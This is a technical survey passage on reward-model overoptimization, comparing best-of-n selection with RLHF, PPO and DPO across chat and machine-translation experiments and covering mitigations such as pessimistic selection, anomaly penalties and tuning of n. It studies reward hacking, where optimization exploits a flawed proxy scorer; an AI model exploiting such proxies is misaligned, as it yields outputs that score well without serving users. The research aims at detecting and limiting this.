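A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization than the smaller one, just as better translation models had less to gain from selection. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same, so at least in this setup, the better model did not exploit the proxy any faster.

The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a reward model, the gold model, as the ground truth. The gold and proxy models share an architecture and may make the same errors, and the gold model's preferences don't capture any gap between what raters choose and what people want, so overoptimization could well be worse in practice.

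### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL

For the same KL divergence, best-of-n initially gained more true reward than reinforcement learning, but its true reward also peaked at a much lower KL divergence. This could mean that training is safer, because the model can move further before quality falls, or that it is less efficient.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward, such as how often it uses each of several equally good phrasings. These changes add KL divergence without exploiting the proxy reward. Best-of-n changes only how often outputs of each reward rank appear, so nearly all of its KL divergence comes from raising the score.

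When the researchers compared the methods at the same proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but peaked at a higher gold reward. The higher peak favours training somewhat, although the experiment used one reinforcement learning algorithm with mostly default settings.

A KL penalty, the standard safeguard in RLHF, made training settle at a smaller KL divergence but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

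Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality for DPO-type methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true quality. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form that describes best-of-n, fitted them about equally well, so the data confirm the rise and fall but don't determine the curve's exact shape.

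A better-founded remedy for training is to collect new preference labels on the changed model's outputs and retrain the proxy. If $k$ such rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement learning curve implies an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. Gao and colleagues calculated this gain but did not test it experimentally. The calculation also implies that new labels do not reduce the loss contained in $\alpha$.

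### How much optimization the preference data can support

The 2022 experiments showed that more preference data helps, and that fewer than about 2,000 comparisons left the proxies close to chance. They gave no clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward obeys

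$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, is the general bound on what a given KL divergence can buy. The second comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even perfect use of the data can therefore do no better than find the best of those $2pM$ responses.

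Adding data raises the second limit slowly. Doubling the limit requires quadrupling the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so a thousand comparisons would have to become about a trillion. The model also suggests that the amount of optimization, $K$, should grow like $\log(pM)$. For best-of-n, this means that the useful pool size grows in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

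Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which the gold reward peaked. With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak's height. But $\log M$ fit almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy, so the results support strongly diminishing returns more clearly than they support the exact formula.

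The same pattern appeared when best-of-n was replaced with the exponential form that RLHF targets. This form was approximated by reweighting the sampled responses, so the result applies to the ideal outcome of training rather than to a trained model.

### Coverage, and why a single n cannot do everything

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method can do if it only samples from a model and scores the samples with an imperfect reward model $\hat r$. They measure the scorer's error by its mean squared difference from the true reward $r^*$ on ordinary outputs:

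$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

Success means coming close to the average true reward of some better policy $\pi^*$. The shortfall is called regret. How hard this is depends on coverage, which measures how readily the reference policy produces the outputs that $\pi^*$ favours:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

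A low $C$ means good coverage. For example, if the reference policy answers a question correctly 1 percent of the time, and $\pi^*$ always gives those same correct answers, every correct answer is 100 times as probable under $\pi^*$, so $C$ is 100.

For best-of-n with enough samples, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C}{n} \;+\; \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the range of the reward. The first term is the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as $\pi^*$ would produce, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the damage from the scorer's errors. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as probable as before, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this can raise the average error from $\varepsilon$ to at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. In the example with 1 percent worthless outputs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so this term reaches 1, the whole range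 of quality, at 100 samples. By then the actual chance of returning a worthless output is 63 percent.

The best n balances the two terms and gives a regret of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can guarantee a regret below about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/2}$, and that another method achieves this bound. With $C\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and constants ignored, the regret is 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for the other method. Best-of-n does worse because n has to be large to find good outputs but small to avoid the scorer's errors.

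However, if $\pi^*$ makes no output more than $C_\infty$ times as probable as the reference policy does, best-of-n achieves the better rate, with $C_\infty$ in place of $C$, using about $C_\infty$ samples times a logarithmic factor. For tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, $C$ and $C_\infty$ are equal (both are 100 in the example of the correct answers), so best-of-n with the right n is nearly optimal. For long texts of varying quality, $C_\infty$ can be far larger than $C$.

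### A more favourable verdict

Sriraman and Block reach a different conclusion about tuned best-of-n because they change three assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against an ordinary output |
| Scorer's error | Mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$ | Share of ordinary pairs in the wrong order, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ |
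| Distance to the better policy | Coverage, $C$ | $\mathcal{E}_M$, the part of $\pi^*$ that exceeds $M$ times $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Not optimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with a very large n | Can suffer reward hacking | Can suffer reward hacking |

Their upper bound on the loss in win rate again has a term that grows with n and one that shrinks:

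$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}) \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}$$

They also prove that no other method that samples and scores can do much better in the worst case.

If the flawed 1 percent of outputs in the example are harmful instead of worthless, with a true quality of −10, the scorer's squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.21. Its pairwise error stays at 0.02 because these outputs lose to every sound output either way. The best pool size for average quality drops from nine or ten candidates to two, but the best size for win rate stays at nine or ten because a win rate counts a disastrous loss the same as a narrow one.

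The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, and the choice between them depends on how much worse the rare failures are than an ordinary bad output. For open-ended chat, where people mostly compare outputs in pairs, win rate is a reasonable goal. Translation researchers instead average MQM penalties, and one garbled segment counts as much as 250 misplaced commas. The analysis by Huang and colleagues seems closer to how they judge quality.

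### Limiting the advantage of the highest scores

If the scorer is least reliable for the highest-scoring outputs, selection can favor them less strongly. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the candidate's score, so a small $\lambda$ gives high-scoring candidates less of an advantage.

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, inference-time pessimism, uses weights that rise in a straight line:

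$$w(y) = \max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\tau}{\beta}\right\}$$

The method first draws n candidates and sets the threshold $\tau$ so that the average weight is 1. It excludes candidates that score below $\tau$. It then goes through a set of samples in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. A larger $\beta$ keeps the output closer to an ordinary sample. This procedure approximates the best solution to a reward objective with a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. Because $\beta$ limits those increases regardless of n, the performance guarantee no longer worsens as n grows.

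Sriraman and Block's own, simpler variant draws n candidates, keeps the top-scoring $1/M$ of them and returns one of these at random. Because this fraction is fixed, drawing more candidates makes the cut-off more precise without making the selection stricter.

The comparison below applies the rules to the example in which 1 percent of outputs are worthless, using a very large pool and the best setting for each of the three new methods.

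| Selection rule | Setting | Chance of a worthless output | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| Best-of-n | n = 256 | 92% | 0.08 |
| Soft best-of-n | λ = 11 | 10% | 0.82 |
| Inference-time pessimism | β = 0.028 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Random choice from the top share | M = 7 | 7% | 0.87 |

All three methods keep a large pool of candidates from making the chosen output worse. Soft best-of-n does no better than ordinary best-of-n with ten samples, while the other two do slightly better because they spread probability more evenly over the good outputs. This ranking depends on which outputs the scorer misjudges. If its highest scores were reliable, ordinary best-of-n would do better than all three.

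In experiments, pessimism has helped more clearly with bad reward models than with good ones. Huang and colleagues compared their pessimistic method with best-of-n at 8,192 samples, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with four reward models on three sets of questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the unaided model, while pessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more than pessimism did (12.1 against 12.0 percent, and 13.1 against 12.4).

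Pessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ and left n at its maximum. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in these experiments.

Pessimism needs a second setting, $\beta$, whose ideal value depends on coverage and the scorer's error, which nobody knows in advance. Pessimism also relies on the size of the scores, and Sriraman and Block construct cases where this makes its win rate much worse than that of choosing from the top share, which uses only the ranking. Their variant still requires a good choice of $M$, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method wherever people can tune n.

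### Penalizing unusual candidates

Methods that limit the advantage of high scores treat all high-scoring outputs with suspicion. One could instead lower the scores of only those candidates that look unlike the model's normal output. Regularized best-of-n, which Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues published in 2025, does this by adding the MBR objective to the reward:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y\in C}\; \Big[r(x,y) + \beta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y,y_j)\Big]$$

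A candidate then needs both a high reward and reasonable similarity to the rest of the pool. In the earlier example with four translations, QE reranking chose the outlier D and MBR decoding chose A. Adding $\beta$ times the mean utility to the QE score selects D if $\beta$ is below 0.15, A if it is above 0.6, and B in between. B had the second-highest value on both measures, so the combination can select a compromise that neither method would choose alone.

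This requires a utility metric and a choice of $\beta$, but no further training. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that the computation grows with the square of the pool size. This is a serious problem if each comparison runs a neural metric, but less so if the similarity comes from embeddings, which are computed only once per candidate. The harder problem, which MBR decoding shares, is that the added term favours a mistake if most of the pool makes it. A rare but correct translation of an idiom also looks as unusual as an exploit.

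Yu and colleagues detect unusual outputs in another way, with a penalty that they call caution. They take the internal features that the reward model computes from a response and train a second, smaller network to predict them. The training data are ordinary responses from the language model, without any labels. The second network learns to predict well for responses of a familiar kind and tends to fail on unfamiliar ones. At selection time, its prediction error $a(x,y)$ lowers the score:

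$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y\in C}\; \big[\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, a(x,y)\big]$$

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a reward model known to be exploitable, and up to 512 candidates. The second network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so MATH-500 (harder maths) and BIG-Bench Hard (a varied set of reasoning tasks) tested whether the penalty works on unfamiliar prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

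| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, combining the penalty with the reward model removed most of the decline and raised the peak by about 3 points. On the other two sets, the penalty did better alone, because the reward model was so misleading that choosing the most familiar response worked better. No setting that gives such a reward model much weight can be expected to work well.

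Part of the gain may come from tasks where good answers follow a fixed format, which makes familiarity a good guide to quality. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final answer line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On a different question, the penalty raised a short, correctly formatted solution from 976th place to first. Creative writing or unusual source texts would be a harder test of the penalty.

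The second network also has to predict features well for familiar responses but not for unfamiliar ones. Larger versions predicted the features more accurately, but selection with them was slightly less accurate at 512 candidates (78.4 to 80.2 percent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 for the lightweight versions), because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well. Predicting the features of a random network, as an older reinforcement learning technique does, worked clearly worse. The method adds about as much computation as scoring each candidate a second time. The penalty's weight also needs tuning, though fairly high weights all worked well on GSM8K.

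### Finding the peak

Each of these remedies has a setting whose right value depends on how reliable the scorer is. Choosing that value requires measuring true quality on at least some outputs, because the proxy reward rises whether or not quality does.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a procedure called HedgeTune for doing so. It starts from a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score, and replaces each proxy score with its rank $u$ between 0 and 1. This gives a curve $q(u)$, the average true quality of outputs at each rank. Since the best of n draws has rank density $nu^{n-1}$, the expected quality for any n follows from the curve, without any new experiment. The best n is where the derivative is zero:

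$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0$$

In the example with 1 percent worthless outputs, the solution is about 9.5. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that true quality and proxy rank are uncorrelated among the outputs it returns, so favouring higher ranks a little more would no longer help.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the quality curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. That seems too broad. Suppose quality is 1 for outputs that the scorer ranks between the top 20 and the top 5 percent or in the top 0.01 percent, and 0 for all others. The expected quality of best-of-n then rises from 0.15 at n = 1 to 0.49 at n = 10, falls to 0.02 at n = 200, and rises to nearly 1 at n = 100,000. Real scorers may rarely behave like this, but examining the whole curve is safer than trusting the first solution.

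One test used a proxy that was deliberately made wrong about the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the right $\lambda$ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A second test used small proxies trained on a larger reward model's preferences, a quarter of which were wrong. The tuned methods again avoided the decline in true reward. With some proxies, though, any selection lowered true reward, so the correct setting was $\lambda = 0$, which picks a candidate at random.

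A third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. For uniformly distributed rewards, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same mean proxy reward. It therefore closely approximates the ideal result of RLHF, with one parameter to set and no training. It also shares RLHF's faults, since an RLHF-trained model is optimized for the same flawed proxy.

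HedgeTune needs true scores for many outputs. A stronger reward model or an LLM judge can approximate them, but then selection is tuned to that model's scores, including its errors. HedgeTune also finds one setting for all prompts, although a scorer may be reliable on some and not on others.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, reduce the number of true scores to one per prompt. Their method suits a company that has logged one response to each of many prompts, with some measure of success, and can draw further samples from the model but can't see its probabilities. For each prompt, it draws a pool of extra responses and scores them with the proxy. It then estimates the quality that best-of-n would achieve in two parts:

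$$\widehat{V}_n = \text{predicted quality of the winner} \;+\; n u^{\,n-1}\,\big(\text{observed quality} - \text{predicted quality}\big)$$

The predictions can come from any model that estimates true quality. The first part averages them over all pools of size n drawn from the samples. The second part corrects them using the logged response, whose rank is $u$. This correction is weighted by the factor by which best-of-n changes that response's probability (repeated responses require a slightly longer expression). Averaged over many prompts, the correction removes the bias even if the prediction model is poor.

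Large pools are also hard to evaluate because only the few logged responses near the very top are informative. A logged response that beats 90 percent of the pool has a weight of 3.8 for n = 8 and practically zero for n = 256. In simulations with a flawed prediction model, estimates based on predictions alone were off by 0.05 at n = 8 and 0.37 at n = 256. The corrected estimate was off by 0.003 or less on average, but its 95 percent confidence interval widened from 0.05 to 0.46.

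Schweisthal and colleagues offer two rules for choosing n, the number of candidates. The first picks the n with the highest estimated value. The second computes a lower confidence limit for each n's improvement over a single sample and picks the n with the highest limit, or n = 1 if no limit is positive. With enough data, the second rule has a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, of doing no worse than a single sample. On GSM8K, with a strong reference model and a weak scorer, always using 256 candidates often lowered accuracy. Both rules lowered it much less often, and the second rule did so least often.

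The guarantee is less useful for translation, where the usual baseline is greedy decoding. A given pool size could produce better translations than one random sample but worse ones than greedy decoding, so the comparison would have to include greedy outputs and their true scores.

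## Does selection or training give better outputs from the same reward?

In theory, the two methods perform almost equally on the same reward, with best-of-n having a slightly higher win rate and ideal training a slightly higher mean reward. Experiments are needed to show which method gives people better outputs, but few run both on the same model with the same scorer. The most complete comparison is from translation.

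### PPO against selection in translation

Ramos and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large separately on four datasets. Two were large WMT collections, filtered with COMET-QE to the best 500,000 sentence pairs for English–German and 300,000 for English–French. The other two were small, unfiltered collections of talks, with 215,000 and 242,000 pairs. They then applied two methods to each fine-tuned model. One trained the model further with PPO on its own beam search translations. The other left the model unchanged and used a metric to choose among 100 sampled translations per sentence. COMET was used both as a PPO reward and as the utility metric for MBR decoding, and COMET-QE both as a PPO reward and as the scorer for reranking.

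Each cell of the table gives BLEU, COMET and BLEURT, in that order, and higher is better for all three.

| Method | English–German, large | English–French, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 35.5 / 85.5 / 75.9 | 35.6 / 80.5 / 68.1 | 32.8 / 84.8 / 74.8 | 41.5 / 84.4 / 73.3 |
| PPO with COMET | 35.9 / 86.7 / 75.7 | 36.6 / 82.2 / 67.6 | 34.2 / 85.1 / 74.4 | 44.5 / 85.2 / 72.8 |
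| MBR with COMET | 33.6 / 88.0 / 76.5 | 34.9 / 85.0 / 69.8 | 33.3 / 86.7 / 75.6 | 39.0 / 86.8 / 75.0 |
| PPO, then MBR, both with COMET | 34.9 / 88.1 / 76.9 | 36.0 / 84.4 / 69.2 | 33.8 / 86.1 / 74.9 | 44.2 / 86.3 / 73.6 |
| PPO with COMET-QE | 36.0 / 86.7 / 75.9 | 36.3 / 82.4 / 68.1 | 34.5 / 85.3 / 74.7 | 44.6 / 85.3 / 72.9 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE | 31.5 / 87.1 / 75.9 | 30.0 / 82.8 / 66.2 | 32.3 / 86.4 / 75.6 | 42.5 / 86.6 / 74.0 |
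| PPO, then reranking, both with COMET-QE | 32.7 / 87.3 / 76.3 | 32.6 / 83.4 / 67.6 | 33.0 / 86.4 / 75.4 | 43.3 / 86.5 / 73.7 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE, then MBR with COMET | 33.7 / 88.1 / 76.7 | 34.3 / 84.8 / 69.5 | 33.5 / 86.7 / 75.8 | 39.4 / 87.0 / 75.3 |
| PPO with COMET-QE, then MBR with COMET | 34.6 / 88.2 / 77.2 | 35.5 / 84.9 / 70.0 | 34.2 / 86.6 / 75.4 | 44.1 / 86.7 / 74.0 |

When both methods used COMET, MBR decoding scored 1.3 to 2.8 COMET points higher than PPO. The gap was wider with COMET-QE. On the large English–French set, PPO raised the COMET-QE score from 13.5 to 17.7, while reranking raised it to 39.1. But reranking also lowered BLEU from 35.6 to 30.0 and BLEURT from 68.1 to 66.2, so much of its COMET-QE gain probably came from errors in the metric.

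Ramos and colleagues conclude that training generalizes better. PPO with COMET raised BLEU on all four datasets, while MBR with COMET lowered it on three. Their two other lexical metrics, chrF and METEOR, mostly moved with BLEU. On every dataset, however, PPO with COMET lowered BLEURT, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, while MBR with COMET raised it, by 0.6 to 1.7. Training improved more metrics than selection did, but the additional ones were lexical.

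It is hard to tell which column is more reliable. BLEU can badly underrate selection, since it fell by almost nine points in the 2022 experiment where translators preferred the MBR output. BLEURT probably overrates translations selected with COMET, because both metrics were trained on much the same human ratings. All of these scores are automatic, so they don't show which method a translator would have preferred.

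The claim that selection scores higher on the metric used as the reward also has an exception. When Ramos and colleagues used BLEU as the reward for both methods, PPO training gave higher BLEU scores than selection on all four datasets, by up to 0.6 points. Perhaps BLEU is too erratic on single sentences to be a reliable way to choose among 100 candidates, while training averages its errors over many sentences.

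PPO seems to have changed the models little. It learned from beam search outputs, which vary much less than samples, and it raised COMET by only 0.3 to 1.7 points. A stronger training run might have narrowed the gap on COMET, but it might also have exploited the metric more.

### Side effects of preference training

Training on a metric with preference pairs takes less compute than PPO, but it has its own problems. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took the 13-billion-parameter translation model from the original CPO work and trained it on the same data once with CPO, which used both the chosen and the rejected translation of each sentence, and once with SFT, which used only the chosen one. They used xCOMET-QE, a reference-free version of XCOMET, to determine which translations were chosen and which were rejected. They tested the models on ten translation directions with greedy decoding.

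For translation into English, CPO raised xCOMET-QE from 87.8 to 90.0 and chrF from 58.5 to 59.8. For translation out of English, the metrics gave conflicting results.

| Training | Source of the candidates | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.9 | 81.2 | 49.5 |
| SFT | Own output, GPT-4, human reference | 92.4 | 81.7 | 50.3 |
| CPO | Own output, GPT-4, human reference | 92.8 | 83.6 | 47.7 |
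| CPO | Own output, GPT-4 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 50.7 |
| CPO | Own output, human reference | 92.2 | 83.2 | 46.8 |
| CPO | Own samples only | 92.7 | 82.9 | 49.0 |
| CPO | Own samples only, tuned pairs | 92.9 | 83.5 | 49.1 |

CPO raised CometKiwi, a related metric that was not used to make the pairs, by 2.4 points, but lowered chrF by 1.8. SFT on the same chosen translations raised both metrics, though CometKiwi by only half a point. The rejected translations therefore account for the chrF loss and most of the CometKiwi gain. On xCOMET-QE, however, SFT alone gave more than half of CPO's gain.

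The human references caused the problem. Without them, CPO raised chrF to 50.7, but most of the CometKiwi gain disappeared too. A harsher test always used the reference as the chosen translation and a machine translation as the rejected one. SFT on those references still improved all three metrics, but CPO made the model worse than it had been before training, lowering xCOMET-QE from 91.9 to 87.0 and chrF from 49.5 to 39.8. Using chrF to make the pairs did similar damage, because a reference compared with itself gets a perfect chrF score and is always chosen.

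This looks like a consequence of the CPO loss, which rewards any change that separates the chosen output from the rejected one. If the chosen translation is always human and the rejected one is always machine-generated, the model can lower the loss by avoiding features typical of machine translation, which its own good translations also have.

This problem is smaller when the pairs come from the model's own samples. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues drew 50 translations per sentence and made pairs in which the chosen translation scored no lower than the model's ordinary output and the rejected one no higher. They also matched the average scores of the earlier pairs, so that differences in quality could not explain a different result. The drop in chrF shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5, while the gain on CometKiwi fell from 2.4 points to 1.7.

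Using a single source also let the researchers control the quality of each translation in a pair. In the best of nine datasets, the chosen translations were about 5 percent above the model's ordinary quality and the rejected ones about 10 percent below it. Datasets with very bad rejected translations or very wide quality gaps did worse. The researchers picked this combination by its score on the test set, so its small advantage may not carry over to other data.

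Selection can reasonably be compared only with training on the model's own samples, because neither method then uses knowledge from GPT-4 or human translators. Completing the comparison would have required reranking those same 50 samples with xCOMET-QE, but the study used greedy decoding throughout.

A lower chrF score doesn't prove that CPO harmed the translations, just as lower BLEU scores didn't prove it for MBR decoding. Some human evidence favours training. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, trained a multilingual model on pairs labelled by a QE metric, and human raters confirmed that its translations improved. The model improved even in languages left out of this training, which would be surprising if it had mainly learned the metric's quirks in particular languages.

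Other work finds that training can pick up the metric's bias towards fluent but inaccurate text, as selection did with Gemini. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *M2PO*, attribute misleading rewards in preference training to QE metrics that miss partial hallucinations and omissions. Yin, Deguchi and colleagues (2025), in *NTTSU at WMT2025 General Translation Task*, trained Qwen3-14B on pairs labelled by MetricX-24. In one example, the model's translation became smoother and its MetricX error score improved from 6.34 to 4.99, but it weakened "froth over", which expresses anger, to mere dissatisfaction and misread "anti" as a prohibition. A second round of training, on pairs chosen for how completely the translation covered the source, corrected both errors, but MetricX scored the corrected translation worse, at 5.54.

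### Chat models

Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra compute on each answer, often use techniques related to best-of-n selection. But few tests compare selection directly with DPO or PPO, and most of the ones people cite are several years old.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling on dialogue. A reward model trained on the same preference data chose the best of the 128 samples, and GPT-4 judged the results. With a single sample per prompt, DPO did about as well as best-of-128. In a 2024 dialogue experiment by Gui and colleagues, selection had a small advantage because best-of-8 changed response length less than most trained models did at comparable win rates.

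More recent papers tend to treat the question as settled. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) states that numerous studies show best-of-n can outperform training-based methods, and cites the overoptimization experiments by Gao and colleagues. Those experiments support the claim only weakly, because reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true reward than best-of-n when Gao and colleagues compared the two at equal proxy reward.

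Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, likewise describe best-of-n as competitive with RLHF, citing earlier studies, and use it as a substitute for RLHF when they test reward models. Their results do show how much best-of-n depends on the reward model. They drew 64 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had different reward models select among them. The language-model judge from Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, then scored the selected answers. The score was 65.9 with a reward model fine-tuned on about 7,000 human comparisons and 72.4 with one fine-tuned on about 800,000. A version of the second model that was first trained on millions of forum votes raised the score to 74.6.

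The spread was smaller for a 72-billion-parameter model, from 88.5 to 90.8, and the ranking also depended on the judge. On AlpacaEval, which also uses a language model as judge, using the forum votes lowered the 7-billion model's best score from 53.2 to 51.0. Correcting for response length removed almost all of this difference. To interpret a best-of-64 result for chat, readers therefore need to know which reward model and judge were used.

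*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) notes that if PPO uses a reward model trained on more data than DPO's preference pairs contain, PPO's advantage over DPO may come from the extra data. The same objection applies to comparisons of DPO with best-of-n that use a strong public reward model.

That work also gives one reason head-to-head tests are rare. The standard chat benchmarks evaluate every model through one pipeline, so the researchers left best-of-n out of the evaluation and used it to make better training pairs instead. With those pairs, DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.5 to 26.0 percent. For online DPO, which gathers new pairs as the model changes, it rose from 33.2 to 34.1 percent.

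### Do the gains add up?

A developer can train a model on a reward and then use the same reward to select among its outputs. How much selection adds depends on how training has changed the spread of the outputs.

In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, suppose training reaches the exponential form at the KL divergence of best-of-4. The average reward rises by 1.13 standard deviations and the spread stays the same, so best-of-4 selection on top adds its full 1.03. If training instead copies the best-of-4 distribution exactly, it has already removed most of the weaker outputs. Selecting the best of four from the new model is then equivalent to selecting the best of 16 from the old one, for a total gain of 1.77. Training accounts for 1.03 of that, and selection adds only 0.74. A model that always gave the same answer to a prompt would gain nothing from selection.

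The results from Ramos and colleagues look more like the later cases. On the large English–German set, PPO with COMET added 1.2 COMET points, MBR added 2.5, and the two together added 2.6. On the other three datasets, the combination scored lower on COMET than MBR alone. PPO presumably made the samples more alike, leaving less variety for MBR to select from.

Combining PPO and MBR still raised BLEU by 0.6 to 5.0 points over MBR alone when PPO used COMET-QE and MBR used COMET, while COMET scores stayed within 0.2 points. BLEURT rose on the two large datasets and fell on the small ones. These results suggest that training first does little to raise the score that selection maximizes, but keeps the selected translations closer in wording to the references.

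Several teams at WMT 2025 combined the two methods. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs and then ran MBR decoding over 64 candidates, with MetricX-24 as the main scorer in both steps. The table shows their ablations, where lower MetricX scores are better. They evaluated the effect of training on the 2024 test data and the effect of decoding on the 2025 data, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

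| Step | Test set | English–Japanese, MetricX-24 | Japanese–Chinese, MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training of the original model | 2024 | 4.44 → 4.32 | 3.51 → 3.43 |
| Preference training after further pretraining and SFT | 2024 | 4.97 → 4.29 | 5.43 → 3.57 |
| MBR instead of beam search, on the submitted model | 2025 | 4.9 → 4.2 | 4.9 → 4.7 |

For Japanese–Chinese, the first row includes the second round of training, on how completely a translation covers its source, and the second row does not.

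MBR decoding also improved scores on two QE metrics that it had not used. CometKiwi rose from 74.7 to 77.2 for English–Japanese and from 63.1 to 64.8 for Japanese–Chinese. A model can therefore still gain metric points from selection after preference training on the same metric. The ablations don't include MBR decoding on the model before preference training, so we can't tell whether training reduced that gain. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that relying so heavily on one metric may have biased their system. They also suggest that some of the improvement came from long documents, where beam search tends to carry an early mistake forward and MBR decoding is less likely to keep an output that has gone wrong.

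The second row also shows how much a result can depend on which model is used for comparison. Further pretraining and SFT made the English–Japanese model worse than the original Qwen model. Preference training then improved it by 0.68 points, leaving it only 0.15 points better than the original. The Japanese–Chinese model ended up slightly worse than the original, and the team left further pretraining and SFT out of its submission.

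*SH at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task* (Shiroma, 2025) reports scores for each stage of another English–Japanese system. Preference training raised COMET from 83.7 to 84.5 and lowered BLEU from 49.9 to 48.1. In every training pair, the human reference was the chosen translation and the model's own output was the rejected one. This arrangement did a lot of damage with CPO but at most mild harm here. MBR decoding over 12 candidates then raised COMET to 87.6 and BLEU to 49.5.

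MBR decoding, the final step, looks far more effective than the preference training, but the comparison is biased in its favour. COMET made up 80 percent of the utility that MBR decoding maximized, while the preference training used no metric. The candidates came from models with and without preference training, and from separate models that revised their translations, so the pool held more than any single model could produce. Half of the methods for generating candidates used greedy decoding, whereas the single outputs in the comparison were random samples.

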